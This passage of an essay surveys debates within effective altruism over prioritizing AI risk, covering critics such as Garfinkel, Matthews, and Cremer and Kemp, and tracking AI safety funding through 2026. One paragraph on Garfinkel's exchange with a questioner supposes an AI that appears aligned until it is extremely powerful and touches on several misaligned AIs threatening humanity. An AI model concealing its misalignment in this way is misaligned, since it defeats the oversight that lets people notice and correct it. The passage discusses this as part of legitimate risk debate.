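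Another possibility was that early decisions about AI would become permanent. Gloor had used the United States Constitution as an encouraging precedent. Garfinkel mentioned it too, but he thought that few human choices, apart from some involving the major religions, had lasted more than a few centuries. He also thought that people could rarely have predicted which choices would turn out well, and he doubted that anyone would soon make a truly irreversible decision about AI.

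The remaining route was a catastrophic accident, which is the main concern of alignment research. Garfinkel spent longest on this case and returned to it two years later in a long interview for 80,000 Hours, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He then answered written questions about the interview.

One reader asked whether the comparison with 1780 depends on how gradually AI develops. If the first human-level AI became more powerful than the rest of the world, anyone who had influenced its design would have a huge effect on the future. Garfinkel agreed in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, and explained why people at the start of farming could not have steered its effects. There were many independent communities, and farming gave those that adopted it an advantage. The others had to take it up, lose influence or submit, so farming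 spread even though people often preferred to hunt and gather. Norms and institutions also drifted over the following centuries.

AI might differ in both respects. If progress were sudden and concentrated, one political community might become strong enough to end that kind of competition. If people later handed nearly all decisions to machines, values and institutions might also stop drifting. In the 2018 talk, Garfinkel had already accepted that such a handover was fairly plausible over a very long period, but he did not expect people today to have much control over it if it took a thousand years.

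### Sudden jumps and separate goals

According to Garfinkel, most published arguments about catastrophic accidents relied on a similar scenario. A single AI system rapidly becomes far more capable than any other, its makers give it a simple goal, and it pursues that goal in ways they never intended. In Bostrom's example, the AI paralyses people's faces into grins.

Garfinkel doubted that one system would make such a jump. He also thought the story reversed the usual order of machine learning, in which researchers first choose a goal or source of feedback and the system then becomes more capable as it learns. The story relied on the difficulty of stating human preferences precisely, but machines had already learned to recognize faces and fly helicopters, and nobody can state precisely how to do those things either.

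Garfinkel illustrated the point about goals in 2020 with a cleaning robot whose only aim is to minimize dust. Its makers would see during training that this was a bad goal, probably before the robot had learned to open a door and certainly before it could take over the world. For such a robot to kill everyone, the best available methods of teaching it human preferences would have to fail disastrously, and its makers would have to miss every earlier sign of the problem. He was skeptical of both. If a method tended to make systems deceptive, he expected people to catch some failed or harmless deceptions first.

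Garfinkel's questioner replied that an AI might look perfectly aligned until it became extremely powerful, because no training could reproduce the situation of being the most powerful agent on Earth, and a small flaw might appear only then. Garfinkel answered that he expected progress to be gradual, with countless training runs on many systems of intermediate ability over several years, which would give people many chances to notice and correct mistakes. He conceded that the risk would presumably be higher if progress came in jumps. He also agreed that a world with several badly misaligned AIs would be in danger, and compared humanity's position to that of gorillas who hope that warring groups of humans will keep one another in check.

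Another reader doubted that goals and abilities must develop together, and cited GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 learned to predict text, and its users then directed it to whatever task they wanted. It is less like Garfinkel's robot than like the old picture, in which a system becomes capable first and receives its goal later. Developers have roughly kept this order, training a model on enormous amounts of text before training it to be helpful. The results support Garfinkel on a different point, because these models have learned a great deal about what people want without anyone specifying it.

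Garfinkel also complained that hardly any experts had written detailed criticism of the classic arguments. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a reply to the talk, agreed that the case had no good critics. It suggested that researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun found the arguments too obviously misguided to be worth engaging with. Karnofsky had concluded by 2016 that the strong counterarguments he once imagined did not exist. If the reply is right, the experts' silence was poor evidence for that conclusion. After a reader objected that people on LessWrong had noticed many of the same problems, Garfinkel acknowledged that Robin Hanson and Katja Grace had written good critiques years earlier.

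### How much Garfinkel would still give to AI

Despite his doubts, Garfinkel said in 2018 that work on AI safety and governance stood "head and shoulders" above most areas, because AI offered plausible ways of improving the far future and no cause offered a sure one. He estimated that fewer than a hundred people were working on AI's long-term technical or political problems. About 5% of Open Philanthropy's grants went to AI at the time. Garfinkel did not say what the share should be, but he thought it should depend on arguments that nobody had yet worked out properly, and that working them out might be especially valuable.

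Garfinkel admitted that he could not put a rough minimum on the risk from AI, as he could for nuclear war. A nuclear war over the next century is clearly possible, and he thought it would be hard to be more than 99% sure that humanity would recover from one. Karnofsky had also complained in 2010 that the case for AI lacked such a minimum. Garfinkel still thought that AI was "probably or possibly" the most promising area because it was so neglected, though that reason weakens as more people join the field.

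Two years later, Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century between 0.1% and 1%, which he considered more than enough to justify a lot of work. His estimate was 10 to 100 times lower than Ord's. If Ord was right to put the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, they would be at least three times as dangerous as AI by Garfinkel's estimate. Garfinkel would probably have lowered the pandemic figure too, since he thought it very hard to kill virtually everyone and noted that civilizations had recovered from earlier collapses. He was not confident that the movement had spent too much on AI, even if people had overestimated the risk.

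He also had some sympathy for the view behind moral circle expansion. Leaving tractability aside, he thought improving the future was probably more important than preventing extinction, because a mediocre future could be much worse than the best possible one.

Garfinkel warned his audience to watch for "justification drift", in which people's interest in AI stays the same while their reasons for it change. He admitted that this had happened to him, as he had first worried mainly about accidents but by 2018 worried more about instability. Garfinkel thought the movement should treat such changes as a warning sign, though they can be sensible when the evidence changes.

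### What the progress of 2025 and 2026 changed

Vinding's doubts about timing and generality have held up poorly. In 2018 he listed meaningful conversation and quick learning from a few examples among the things computers could not do. He also thought people might move into new jobs requiring abilities that machines would take centuries to acquire. By 2026 a single AI model could converse, write software, work on advanced mathematics and learn a new task from a few examples. He had expected machines to keep overtaking people gradually, one task at a time, but these models have improved at many tasks at once. Garfinkel's suggestion in the 80,000 Hours interview that the best AI systems might remain fairly specialized looks weaker for the same reason.

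Their doubts that one system would race ahead have held up better. Several companies, in more than one country, have built models of broadly similar ability. However, AI now does some of the research and programming that goes into its successors, which is much closer to what Gloor had in mind than the design software and simulations of 2018 were. Steady progress up to 2018 is therefore no longer good evidence that progress will stay gradual.

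Faster progress in AI has not settled how much leverage people have over its outcome. It makes a thousand-year handover to machines much less likely, so work done today has less time to fade before the handover. But rivalry among companies and governments resembles the conditions in which early farmers could not refuse to farm. Someone who in 2012 had foreseen the AI of 2026 would still have needed to know which actions would make it turn out better.

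We also can't infer from an AI's ability whose interests it will serve. The moral progress that Anthis and Paez describe has been slow, with two centuries between the end of the British slave trade and the neuroscientists' declaration about animals. If the most important decisions about AI's values come within a few years, people will have to make them with roughly the moral circle they have now.

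## Critics of what the AI priority did to the movement

Vinding and Garfinkel asked whether the arguments for prioritizing AI were sound. Other critics worried more about what happened to the movement after many of its members accepted those arguments. Some of their complaints are about fairness and would hold even if AI deserved first place, while others, if correct, are reasons to doubt that it does.

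### A weekend at Google

Dylan Matthews, a columnist at Vox who shared the movement's aims, attended the Effective Altruism Global conference at Google's Quad Campus in Mountain View, California, from July 31 to August 2, 2015. He wrote in *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) that he came away worried because the movement, which had mostly fought global poverty, was turning to funding computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse. Several attendees told him that poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.

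*My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021), a blog post that excerpts the article, includes the answer Matthews commonly heard when he raised doubts. He was told that even a "very, very, very small likelihood" of reducing the risk from AI mattered more than fighting poverty, because 10⁵² people might live in the future, a number that came from Bostrom. Matthews replied that the same logic could defend just about anything, and illustrated this with a story about a wizard.

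This is the problem of Pascal's mugging, which Karnofsky had raised in 2010. Suppose an unarmed stranger asks for $10 and says that otherwise he will use magic to kill 10³⁰ people. You think there is a one in 10²⁰ chance that he is telling the truth. Paying him would then save ten billion lives in expectation, so someone who strictly maximizes expected value would pay. If you lower your estimate to one in 10²⁵, he can raise his threat to 10⁴⁰ people. Anyone who reasons this way will end up serving whoever names the largest number, however poor the evidence.

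Matthews also objected that the probabilities were "literally just made up". He had no faith that anyone could tell whether giving $1,000 to MIRI would cut the chance of AI killing everyone by 10⁻¹⁷, which would save 10³⁵ lives in expectation, or by so much less that it would save a minute fraction of one life.

Scott Alexander (2015), in *Stop Adding Zeroes*, worked out that the smaller of Matthews's figures, which Matthews had treated as a reasonable guess, was 10⁻⁶⁶. To show how small that is, he described a researcher who is about to switch on an unfriendly superintelligence when a tornado carries him off, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow him up, just after a tied presidential election and his second lottery win in a row. Alexander put the odds of all this at about 10⁻⁶⁵, ten times higher than Matthews's figure. He concluded that even invented probabilities have to be believable.

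That refutes the 10⁻⁶⁶ figure, but the argument Matthews had heard still fails. If 10⁵² lives are at stake, a $1,000 donation saves at least one life in expectation whenever it cuts the risk by more than 10⁻⁵², and almost any believable figure is larger than that. The argument therefore favours every project with some chance of preventing extinction, including asteroid monitoring, as Alexander himself pointed out. It gives donors no reason to put AI first. Alexander added that people concerned about AI seldom used the argument and did not depend on it.

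### MIRI's answer

MIRI replied in August 2015 that Matthews had misunderstood its position. It considered an AI catastrophe highly probable if nobody tried to prevent one, and would have turned to other urgent research if it had thought the risk very unlikely. It expected effective altruists who strongly disagreed with it about the future of AI to work on something else, and did not want anyone to donate "just in case". MIRI's own researchers had coined the term "Pascal's Mugging" to describe a mistake.

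The reply quoted Yudkowsky, who in 2013 had distinguished the chance that a whole line of work saves the world from the chance that one more dollar does. One more dollar has only a tiny chance of deciding the outcome of any large project, which is no reason to reject the project. But he thought people should look elsewhere if the whole line of work had only a tiny chance of saving the world, because with so many powerful technologies coming, there ought to be a likelier threat of the same size. MIRI compared its donors to parents who pay into a college fund every month, even though no single payment decides the child's future.

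Bostrom had to clear up the same confusion. At a panel discussion on superintelligence at the conference, he had said that people had a "low" probability of making a difference to AI risk. Matthews and others apparently took him to mean that AI was a speculative cause. When MIRI asked Bostrom about it, he explained that he meant any given member of the audience was very unlikely to save the world from an AI catastrophe, not that the catastrophe itself was unlikely. He likened the work to volunteering in a presidential election. *A response to Matthews on AI risk* uses a similar comparison, close to Beckstead's earlier one with swing-state voters.

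Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a $1 billion research programme would cut the risk of AI killing everyone by one percentage point. A $1,000 donation would pay for a millionth of the programme and so cut the risk by one in 100 million. About seven billion people were alive in 2015, so the donation would save 70 lives in expectation, not counting future people. At GiveWell's figure of about $3,000 per life, the same money spent on bed nets would save a third of a life. Even if the programme might fail, the donation to AI would save more lives in expectation unless the chance of success was below about 1 in 200.

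MIRI was therefore right that the case for AI did not need 10⁵² lives or minuscule probabilities. But the case did need a realistic chance that the research would help, and a high probability of disaster is not evidence that it would. MIRI said disaster would be much less likely if researchers took up the problem, but it did not show how much its own work would contribute. Karnofsky's objections in 2012 had been largely about this.

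### Technologists and their own field

Matthews also complained that the movement's ideas increasingly matched "the class position and interests" of its members. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015), which quotes this complaint, describes the membership as dominated by white men from the technology industry. It looked to Matthews as if computer science majors had persuaded each other that the best way to save the world was to do computer science, though he admitted that he might be overgeneralizing.

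Critics are right that people tend to overrate the importance of what they are good at. But Bostrom and Beckstead, who did much to build the case for prioritizing AI, were philosophers, and Karnofsky gathered at around this time that most AI researchers took little interest in the risk. This bias better explains why the argument spread so easily among people who worked with computers than how it arose. It gave those people good reason to check the argument carefully, but it did not show that the argument was false.

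Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the conference, replied in *Effective altruism is a big tent*. They pointed out that members focused on AI were a minority, and that Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's giving to education, development and renewable energy, had given a featured talk just before the panel. They conceded that the movement could be more diverse and that there was "some truth" in Matthews's charge of self-congratulation.

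They also called it indefensible to dismiss the suffering of people in poverty, and argued that poverty relief helps the long run too, because healthier people become better educated and more productive. This is a good reason not to call poverty a rounding error in conversation, but it doesn't settle how the causes compare. Someone who accepted this argument would still expect the long-run benefits of poverty relief to be very small next to those of work on AI. One reader of the reply argued, in terms that might have satisfied both sides, that many people who would not give their own next dollar to an AI charity would still want some of the world's money to go to AI safety, because it would be strange for a multi-billion-dollar industry to have nobody thinking about what happens if it succeeds.

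Others wanted the movement to distance itself from AI altogether. Jeff Kaufman's *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* (2015) answered them without relying on AI research being worthwhile. Alexander reminded Matthews, who cared deeply about animals, that outsiders could just as easily demand that effective altruists stop talking about chickens.

### The 2018 handbook

The question of who spoke for the movement came up again in 2018, when CEA published the second edition of its *Effective Altruism Handbook*, a free introductory collection of essays and talks. A reader counted the pages and found that AI took up 45.7% of the sections on causes, although only 16% of respondents to the movement's survey had ranked it first. Readers also complained that the articles on global poverty and animal welfare devoted more than half their length to reasons not to choose those causes. Several would have accepted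 the same contents under a title such as "CEA's Guide to Effective Altruism".

Max Dalton, who compiled the book with Stefan Schubert, apologized for not consulting more widely. He said the articles on poverty and animals followed the same plan as the one on the long-term future, and that this article also gave reasons for choosing something else. The extra pieces on AI were mostly conference talks, which he included because newcomers were more likely to misunderstand AI risk than malaria. He offered to make clear that the selection was CEA's own.

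One defender of the book counted the staff of 17 organizations in the movement and found that about two-thirds worked at groups focused on the far future. He thought the most involved people favoured the far future because they had better access to the arguments, though he did not think the count should decide how many pages each cause got. Another reader answered that the count left out effective altruists who fought poverty at a charity such as Oxfam or in a government department, because those employers had no reason to appear in the movement's newsletter.

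The count is also weak evidence about the ranking. If introductory books and talks favour AI, people drawn to AI are more likely to stay and take jobs in the movement, while people drawn to poverty work are more likely to leave. Agreement among the staff could come partly from that process, so outsiders could not tell from it whether the arguments were good.

CEA later accepted most of the criticism. Its *Mistakes we've made* acknowledges that the book claimed to represent the movement's thinking but represented the views of some CEA staff, and it lists several similar failures. From late 2017 until early 2021, the reading list on EffectiveAltruism.org's homepage covered various long-term causes but left out global poverty, the most popular cause in the survey at the time. Guests at the invitation-only EA Leaders Forum came disproportionately from groups with a long-term focus, and CEA eventually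 dropped the word "Leaders" from the event's name.

CEA never promised to give every cause equal weight. While revising the third edition of the handbook, its leaders said they wanted about 70 to 80% of CEA's work to be longtermist. An organization is entitled to such a preference, but readers would have had much less to complain about if CEA had told them about it in 2018.

### A neglected question about poverty

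The movement argued for years about whether AI research was better than bed nets and spent less time asking whether bed nets were the best way to fight poverty. In *Growth and the case against randomista development*, Hillebrandt and Halstead (2020) addressed people who wanted to help the current generation. They criticized "randomista" development, which favours programmes that researchers can test in randomized controlled trials, where chance decides who gets the help. A trial can show whether nets prevent malaria in a set of villages. Testing a country's whole economic policy this way is much harder, though faster growth may benefit almost everyone who lives there.

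Hillebrandt and Halstead had once supported funding trial-tested programmes directly. They now argued that research and advocacy for policies that promote growth could often be "orders of magnitude" more cost-effective. Their formal claims were only that prominent economists had made plausible arguments for this view, that effective altruists had paid those arguments too little attention, and that testing them should become a priority.

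Many readers thought the question worth asking. According to *Inequality is a small problem for EA and economic growth*, the essay won the EA Forum's Decade Review, though at least one reader upvoted it without being persuaded. A critic in *Economic policy in poor countries* disputed its use of an Indian think tank as an example, and argued that trials could teach governments a lot about economic policy, since many taxes can vary from place to place. Growth also isn't neglected in the sense the movement's framework requires, because governments and development economists have long worked on it. Effective altruists' lack of interest therefore doesn't by itself mean that an extra dollar would go far.

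If the essay was right, however, donors had been comparing AI with the wrong alternative. In the example above, AI research beat bed nets as long as it had better than about a 1 in 200 chance of working. Against a growth programme 100 times as good as bed nets, it would need almost an even chance. This should matter to someone who supports AI safety for the sake of people now alive, though it would not sway someone who counts all future generations. But the problem-solver argument would also count against growth, because better policies take decades to pay off and aligned AI might arrive first.

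### Cremer and Kemp

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2021) argued that existing approaches in the academic study of existential risk were "not yet fit for purpose" and might even increase the danger. Kemp worked in the field himself, at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer recalled that by 2021 the two of them thought much of the field's methodology made no sense, and she described the field as one that effective altruists funded, staffed and drove.

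In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer described what happened before she and Kemp published their paper. It had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they had chosen because they expected disagreement. Many reviewers engaged with the arguments and improved them. But others accused the two of bad intentions, and some tried to stop publication, largely for fear of offending important funders. Senior scholars told them privately that researchers who criticized central figures could lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified, but thought it harmful either way. Cremer called for the movement to break up its large funding bodies, protect whistleblowers, pay for critical work and give ordinary members some control over grants.

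The funders' replies were friendly. MacAskill wrote that it pained him to hear what the critics had been through and offered to help anyone who wanted to write in-depth criticism. A commenter from Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had predicted it would be displeased did not speak for it, and the head of EA Funds, another grantmaker, said the organization was interested in paying for critiques. These assurances are evidence of what the funders intended, but they cannot show that the fear was groundless, because a researcher who depends on two or three funders may keep quiet without any threat, and outsiders cannot observe the papers that people decide not to write.

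Other replies defended the funders' right to choose. Some commenters said that it is good judgement to withdraw money from people who consistently argue badly, but that it is hard to tell a bad argument from an unwelcome one. The podcast Critiques of EA (2023) lists a response to Cremer's reforms titled "The EA community does not own its donors' money". Donors do have the legal right to decide, but a field can still learn less than it should when nearly all its money comes from people who agree with each other.

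Dependence on a few funders affects how much confidence anyone should have in the ranking, though it does not make AI less dangerous. If critics were afraid to publish, the shortage of strong criticism that Karnofsky and Garfinkel had both noticed is weaker evidence for the ranking.

Cremer and Kemp's paper also disputed the moral assumptions behind the ranking. The size of an existential risk depends partly on what one counts as humanity's potential. They wrote that people who value virtue, freedom or equality might not find a long future without industry abhorrent. One commenter replied that such a future would bring back the child mortality of earlier centuries, which he put at nearly half. That is a strong objection to giving up industry, but it doesn't answer their point about definitions. Someone who does not count settling space as part of humanity's potential would lose less if AI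 failed to take us there, though just as much if it killed everyone.

Cremer and Kemp also asked why it should be easier to speed up some technologies and slow down others, as Bostrom proposed, than to ban the dangerous ones. If governments could stop everyone from building superintelligence, alignment research would no longer be the main way to prevent a disaster. Critics of the paper complained that it ignored existing answers. A defender of the paper mentioned places that already forbid their governments to use facial recognition. But a city can stop its police from scanning faces without asking anyone else, whereas a ban on superintelligence might need everyone's cooperation, as Yudkowsky had argued. Anyone who accepted the problem-solver argument would also count the lost cures and wealth against a permanent ban.

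## How far money and careers followed

The effective altruism movement as a whole never put nearly all of its money and working time into alignment, as someone certain that it was the master problem would have done. In 2019 effective altruists spent more than four times as much on global health as on AI. But the people most involved in the movement were already more likely to work on AI than on global health, and the movement's largest funder has since shifted its funding substantially toward AI.

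A donor who ranks AI first may still spend little on it, because returns diminish and few AI projects may seem worth funding. A small share of spending therefore doesn't prove that people thought AI unimportant. How much the movement's leaders wanted to spend, and which causes gained when new money arrived, are also evidence of the movement's priorities.

### From two institutes to fifty organizations

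In 2014, MIRI and FHI did almost all of the world's work explicitly aimed at reducing existential risk from superintelligence, and together they spent $1.75 million on it. A tally on the EA Forum tracked the field's spending over the next three years, counting money when organizations spent it, which was often long after donors had announced their gifts.

| Spending on AI safety, $ millions | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
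|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research at nonprofits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Technical research at companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research at universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.26 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

Much of the growth in 2016 began with a donation from Elon Musk. He had publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014, and in January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. His gift was nearly six times what the whole field had spent the year before. The institute used it for research grants, to which Open Philanthropy also contributed. University researchers received their grants in 2015 but spent little until 2016, because university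 bureaucracy delayed the money by months. By then more than 50 organizations had some programme on AI safety.

MIRI was still the largest technical group at the end of 2016, with seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million. This budget was about three times what it had been at the time of the 2009 theft that Karnofsky criticized, and equaled what MIRI and FHI together had spent on AI safety in 2014.

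The rise in spending overstates the growth in research. The tally used a figure of $300,000 a year for each company researcher, including computing and overheads. Several leading researchers had moved from nonprofits and universities to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and such a move could raise a person's cost about tenfold without making them ten times as useful. The company figures were also rough guesses based on conversations with researchers.

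### Open Philanthropy's first large grants

Open Philanthropy made its first longtermist grant in 2015 and soon became the largest funder of AI safety. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* fitted a straight line to the yearly totals for 2015 to 2021. The line rises by about $9 million a year and implies an average yearly total of around $31 million in 2020 dollars.

The totals varied too much from year to year to establish the trend firmly. Without a real trend, random variation would produce a slope at least this steep, up or down, about 11% of the time. A few very large grants account for much of the variation. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts the median Open Philanthropy grant for AI safety at about $257,000 and the average at $1.67 million.

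One of the largest grants went to OpenAI in 2017. Open Philanthropy agreed to give it $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined its board. OpenAI was then a nonprofit whose backers had pledged $1 billion, so it did poorly on the movement's usual test of neglectedness. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money, because it would have some influence over how a leading laboratory handled safety and governance. The decision makes more sense given the pass-through argument, under which a board seat at a laboratory that might build advanced AI could be worth more than the research the same money would buy elsewhere.

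In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University that advises American policymakers. The center studies AI policy, not how to align AI systems. Funding for "AI" thus includes much that is not alignment research, and so do grants for technical work. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorted those grants by purpose in 2024 and found that most supported work such as evaluating systems and training new researchers, while very few went directly to making systems aligned or controllable. The analysis relied mainly on grant names, so it will have misclassified some, and better evaluations may help alignment indirectly. But a donor who accepted Muehlhauser's fourth step, that Friendly AI research was the most promising route, would have spent the money differently.

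By 2023 Open Philanthropy had given about $336 million to AI safety, some 12% of the $2.8 billion it had donated in all.

### What the movement spent in 2019, and what its leaders wanted

Benjamin Todd made the most detailed estimate of how the whole movement divided its resources, in 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). He averaged Open Philanthropy's giving over 2017 to 2019 to smooth out large grants, and added donations through GiveWell and his own guesses for smaller donors. He left out the Gates Foundation and people who did not give in the name of effective altruism, because including such donors could have added billions of dollars for global health and other causes. He called the results "extremely rough".

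Effective altruist funding came to $416 million a year. Global health received $185 million (44%), farm animal welfare $55 million, and AI $40 million (10%), about the same as biosecurity. Benjamin Todd thought it unfair to say that AI dominated the movement.

Labour was divided very differently. Todd used the 2019 EA Survey, in which respondents rated their involvement in the movement from 1 to 5 and could name several problems they worked on. Among those who chose 5, AI accounted for 18% of all the problems mentioned, counting repeats, and global poverty for 6%. He found similar figures among those who chose 4, with slightly less work on longtermist causes.

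To combine money and people, Todd assumed that there were about 2,360 highly engaged members and that a year of one person's work was worth $100,000. He warned that the dollar figure could be wrong by a factor of ten. The middle row below is his estimate, and the other two apply his method with dollar figures ten times lower and ten times higher.

| Assumed value of a year's work | AI's share of all resources | Global poverty's share |
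|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10% | 42% |
| $100,000 | 13% | 30% |
| $1 million | 17% | 11% |

AI gets a larger share of the movement's resources than global poverty only if a year of a committed person's work is worth several hundred thousand dollars. That might be true of a few exceptional researchers, but it is high as an average. Even at $1 million a year, AI would get only about a sixth of the total.

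Todd compared these shares with the answers of people who attended the 2020 EA Coordination Forum, which drew heavily from the staff of longtermist organizations. On average, they wanted 28% of resources to go to AI, double its existing share, and 9% to global poverty, but they did not treat every other cause as secondary to AI. Under the formula used earlier for a funder with ten causes, a 28% share would suit a cause about two and a half times as good as each of the others, while a master problem would justify a much larger share.

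Todd said his own ideal would be similar. He thought the largest proportional gap was in "broad" longtermist work, such as improving how institutions make decisions. The forum's attendees wanted this work to receive 9% of resources, and he estimated that it received 1%. Beckstead had left this kind of work open in 2013 as an alternative to targeted work on a single danger.

Todd also gave two reasons why global health's share of the money was so much larger than its share of the staff. GiveWell attracts many donors who would not give to the movement's other causes. Global health also had proven programmes that could use money at once, while the newer fields were still training people and working out what to fund. The 44% is therefore weak evidence of how the arguments over AI had gone, since many of the donors behind it had never compared the two causes.

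The movement's ordinary donors also gave little to AI safety. Members of Giving What We Can, who pledge at least 10% of their income, donated $22.7 million in 2021. According to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, about a tenth of this went to longtermist charities of all kinds, and perhaps $1 million to AI safety.

### The Future Fund

For a few months in 2022, it looked as if this balance might change quickly. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, founded by the effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried, started a charitable arm called the FTX Future Fund in February. Its staff wanted to make grants quickly and on a large scale. By June the fund had given about $20 million to AI projects in 76 grants. Ought received $5 million to build a research assistant based on a language model, and one person received $50,000 for six months of AI safety research.

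AI was not the fund's largest cause. In the comments on *Historical EA funding data* (2022), a reader sorted the fund's longtermist grants from those months by cause and counted $30 million for biosecurity. The fund also gave about $34 million to building the effective altruism movement. On these figures, AI received about 15% of the fund's grants, a somewhat larger share than Open Philanthropy had given it over the years.

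In September 2022 the fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million to anyone who could substantially change its estimates of the danger from AI. At the time, its staff estimated a 15% chance of an existential catastrophe if people built human-level AI by 2070. Critics had complained that the case for AI depended on invented probabilities, and that researchers were afraid to challenge their funders. The prize addressed both complaints unusually directly, because the fund offered to pay for disagreement and treated its estimate as a guess that should change where the money went if someone showed it was wrong.

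FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, and the fund closed before awarding the prizes. It had given AI safety about $32 million between February and August. Many recipients of donations made after August 11 had to return the money. Open Philanthropy held a similar but smaller contest the following year.

Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety in 2023, according to its public database, so the Future Fund had given about 70% as much in six months as Open Philanthropy did in a full year. No other donor immediately replaced the Future Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, came closest, with about $30 million for AI safety in 2023. It also came much nearer to treating AI as the master problem, putting about $29 million of its $34.3 million (86%) into AI in 2025 and only 7% into biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025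 funding by cause area* (JuanGarcia, 2025).

### The rise in funding since 2024

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026.

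*Open Philanthropy's AI grants* extended the straight-line trend of 2015 to 2021 and predicted $105 million for 2025, less than a third of the actual total. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It also made its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new organization under the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* had counted just over $450 million in AI grants of every kind since the programme began, and Coefficient Giving now expected to commit more than twice that sum in a year.

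Funding for AI also grew relative to funding for the other catastrophic risks. Todd had estimated that AI and biosecurity received about the same amount in 2019, around the time Ord wrote. Coefficient Giving committed $30 million to biosecurity in 2024 and $65 million in 2025, and AI received more than five times as much in both years. Ord's estimates of the two dangers differ by a factor of three, but a larger gap in funding can still be reasonable if AI offers better projects.

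The table below compares AI with global health. Its figures come from different people who used different definitions, so the rows do not form a single series.

| Period | What the total covers | Source | AI | Global health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | All giving under the EA banner, $416 million a year | 80,000 Hours | 10% | 44% |
| 2012 to August 2022 | Public EA grants, $2.6 billion, leaving out causes such as criminal justice | *Historical EA funding data* | Not separated | 63% |
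| Up to 2023 | All Open Philanthropy grants, $2.8 billion | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* | 12% | Not separated |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving, about $1 billion | Coefficient Giving for AI, Moore for global health | About 35% | About 35% |
| 2025 | More than 70 organizations, about $2 billion | Moore, with AI's share calculated below | 19–30% | About 50% |

The totals for 2025 come from Moore (2026), *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, a survey for Giving What We Can. Moore estimated that all catastrophic risks together received about 30% of the money, up from about 20% the year before. That is the upper limit for AI's share. The lower limit is about 19%, because the commitments of Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund add up to $380 million, which is 19% of $2 billion. This lower limit is approximate because some of the money that Coefficient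 Giving committed in 2025 may reach its recipients later.

The increase came almost entirely from Coefficient Giving, which was giving a larger share of its money to catastrophic risks. Moore estimated that, excluding Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, about 40% of funding went to global health and about 20% to catastrophic risks, down from 30% in 2024.

### Did AI take money from other causes?

If AI had become the master problem for funders, other causes should have lost money to it. Jacco (2025), in *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, at first thought this was happening to global health, but withdrew some of the conclusions after readers pointed to missing data. Once the missing data was added, GiveWell appeared to be maintaining its funding.

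Public grant records make it easy to underestimate spending. Funders publish many grants months after making them and never publish others, so the latest year always looks too low. According to one of Jacco's readers, Open Philanthropy's database may have lacked as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. A tally based largely on public records put Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants for 2024 at $63.6 million, while the funder itself reported $168 million, though the two may have defined the field differently. Labels also cause errors. A reader of the 2022 data thought that Open Philanthropy had given only $1.8 million to AI that year, because a grant of more than $13 million carried two labels and the downloaded file kept only "Longtermism".

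Global health funding has grown too. GiveWell moved about $490 million in 2025, not counting money from Coefficient Giving, roughly double the 2024 amount. Government cuts to foreign aid probably prompted some of the new donations. Malaria remained its largest area, but GiveWell (2026) reported that $309 million of its 2025 grants went to programmes other than its top charities. It expected its grants to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, so they could be about the same size as Coefficient Giving's AI commitments that year. Both organizations may count some of the same money as global health funding, because Coefficient Giving (2026) decided in January to renew and increase its support for GiveWell.

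Coefficient Giving also planned to expand its work on farm animals, and it still treated AI as one of about a dozen causes. A funder that practices worldview diversification can give much more to AI work as its total giving grows, without cutting its funding for bed nets.

Smaller organizations working on other catastrophic risks had a harder time. Jacco's breakdown of Open Philanthropy's grants showed that funding for AI had grown while funding for other catastrophic risks had stayed about level. One reader found this hard to reconcile with the state of the organizations, because ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global disaster, had cut its staff heavily and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had also shrunk. Jacco replied that the breakdown left out other funders. Groups like these are the most likely to lose funding if longtermist donors come to accept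 the pass-through argument, because they draw on the same budgets as AI.

### What 80,000 Hours told people to do

80,000 Hours changed its own priorities before recommending the same changes to others. Its founders began with global poverty in 2009, and many of its staff started giving at least 10% of their incomes to global health charities. They then looked into factory farming and the interests of future generations before choosing AI in 2016. AI ranked at or near the top of the organization's scored lists of problems from about then.

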